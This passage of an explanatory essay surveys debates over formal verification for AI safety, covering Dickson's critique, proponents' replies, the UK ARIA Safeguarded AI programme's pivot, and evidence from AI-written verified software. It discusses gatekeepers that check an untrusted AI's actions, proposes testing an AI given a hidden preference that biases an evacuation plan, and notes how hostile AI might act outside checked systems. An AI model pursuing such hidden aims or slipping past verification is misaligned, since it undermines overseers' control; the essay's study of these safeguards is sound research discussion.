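*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The rover's engineers used formal verification to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. The guarantee didn't cover the other 80%, nor the possibility of a broken transistor in the lander's computer.

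Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are also the hardest to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its behavior in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a good model would need detailed starting data, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

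He also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A buyer of a "provably safe" DNA synthesizer would have to confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the machine running it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects such tools to be uncompetitive as an alternative to generally capable AI. The safeguards for the evacuation face the same competitive pressure. The less an AI may decide, the less it can contribute, and some users will prefer an assistant with fewer restrictions.

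### The proponents' replies

One reply is that Dickson attacks stronger claims than the proponents made. A commenter on his essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for instance, DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a fixed list doesn't require simulating a human body, though it misses harmful sequences that aren't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also count upper bounds on the probability of harm as guarantees, whereas Dickson writes as if they mostly promised failure rates of zero.

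In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. He wants an untrusted AI to supply proofs with its designs or actions, and trusted systems to check those proofs. His immediate goal is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. Another commenter objects that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure, so this would be a partial solution at best. Omohundro accepts that this is a potentially huge problem.

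Designing for verification works best for rules about a system's own behaviour. A third commenter explains that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it won't harm any other system would require a description of every way other systems can be harmed. Likewise, a checker can confirm that the evacuation plan uses at most 50 trip slots, but it can't confirm that the buses won't block an ambulance in the next town unless someone has added that town's roads to the model.

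Dalrymple and colleagues respond in three ways to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- **A model can include its own uncertainty.** As in robust optimization, it can allow for a whole set of ways in which people might behave and require the plan to be safe for all of them. But a very wide set may leave no acceptable plan. If buses might use anywhere from 3 to 4 units of fuel, 25 trips could need 100 units, and the town has 90.
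- **An AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be in a world that is predictable enough to model.** This seems plausible, but a model that is accurate enough for an AI may be too complicated for people to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a model has to include human behaviour.
- **Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.** This is a strong argument for writing the assumptions down, and it applies to any solver's formulation. It doesn't make the assumptions true.

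The two sides disagree less about ordinary planning problems than about viruses or misinformation. Fuel use and vehicle capacity are easy to measure, and the effects of a delivery schedule are limited. Dickson accepts that formal verification will help make drones and self-driving cars safer. His objections become stronger the more a decision depends on how people react, or the harder the possible harm is to define.

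They also disagree about how much AI will help. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI models have since written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. He doubted that it would help as much with modelling and specification, and proving a mathematical theorem doesn't test those skills.

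### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by David "davidad" Dalrymple, published its first thesis in early 2024. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that the original goal was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

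The plan changed within months. ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialized AI for the programme but cancelled that work in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

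ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, because people can avoid it by using an equally capable AI that has no gatekeeper. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

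The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove that software and hardware are secure, and a separate team will try to break the results in eight-week cycles. Its possible applications still include planning tools whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and started to build and test tools with companies. This work is useful preparation, but it does not yet show that a gatekeeper makes an untrusted AI's supply decisions safe.

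### What experiments have shown

The best evidence comes from software, where the whole system consists of symbols. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a US defence programme that built formally verified flight-control software from 2012 to 2017, including for a manned helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

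AI has made it much faster to write code with a proof that the code is correct. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a general-purpose AI helped rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a smaller success, in which an automated tool extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers and turned it into ordinary code, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers.

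These results support the claim that AI can do the hard work while a simple program checks it. They don't test the part Dickson disputes, because the benchmark supplied the specifications, and "returns the original data" is much easier to specify than "evacuates the district safely". Ammann agrees that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and says these are still hard to get right for real systems.

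The experiments also didn't use an AI with aims of its own. A direct test would give an AI a hidden preference, such as favouring the north side of the district, and measure how much the final plan favours that side with and without each safeguard. Until someone runs such tests on realistic decisions, the claim that solvers restrain an untrusted AI rests on reasoning that is strong for the computation but weaker for the formulation.

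ARIA's plans still depend partly on trust. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can speed up formal verification without being trusted blindly, but lists as an open question how much this depends on the agents being aligned and reliable. The programme is therefore monitoring whether leading models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
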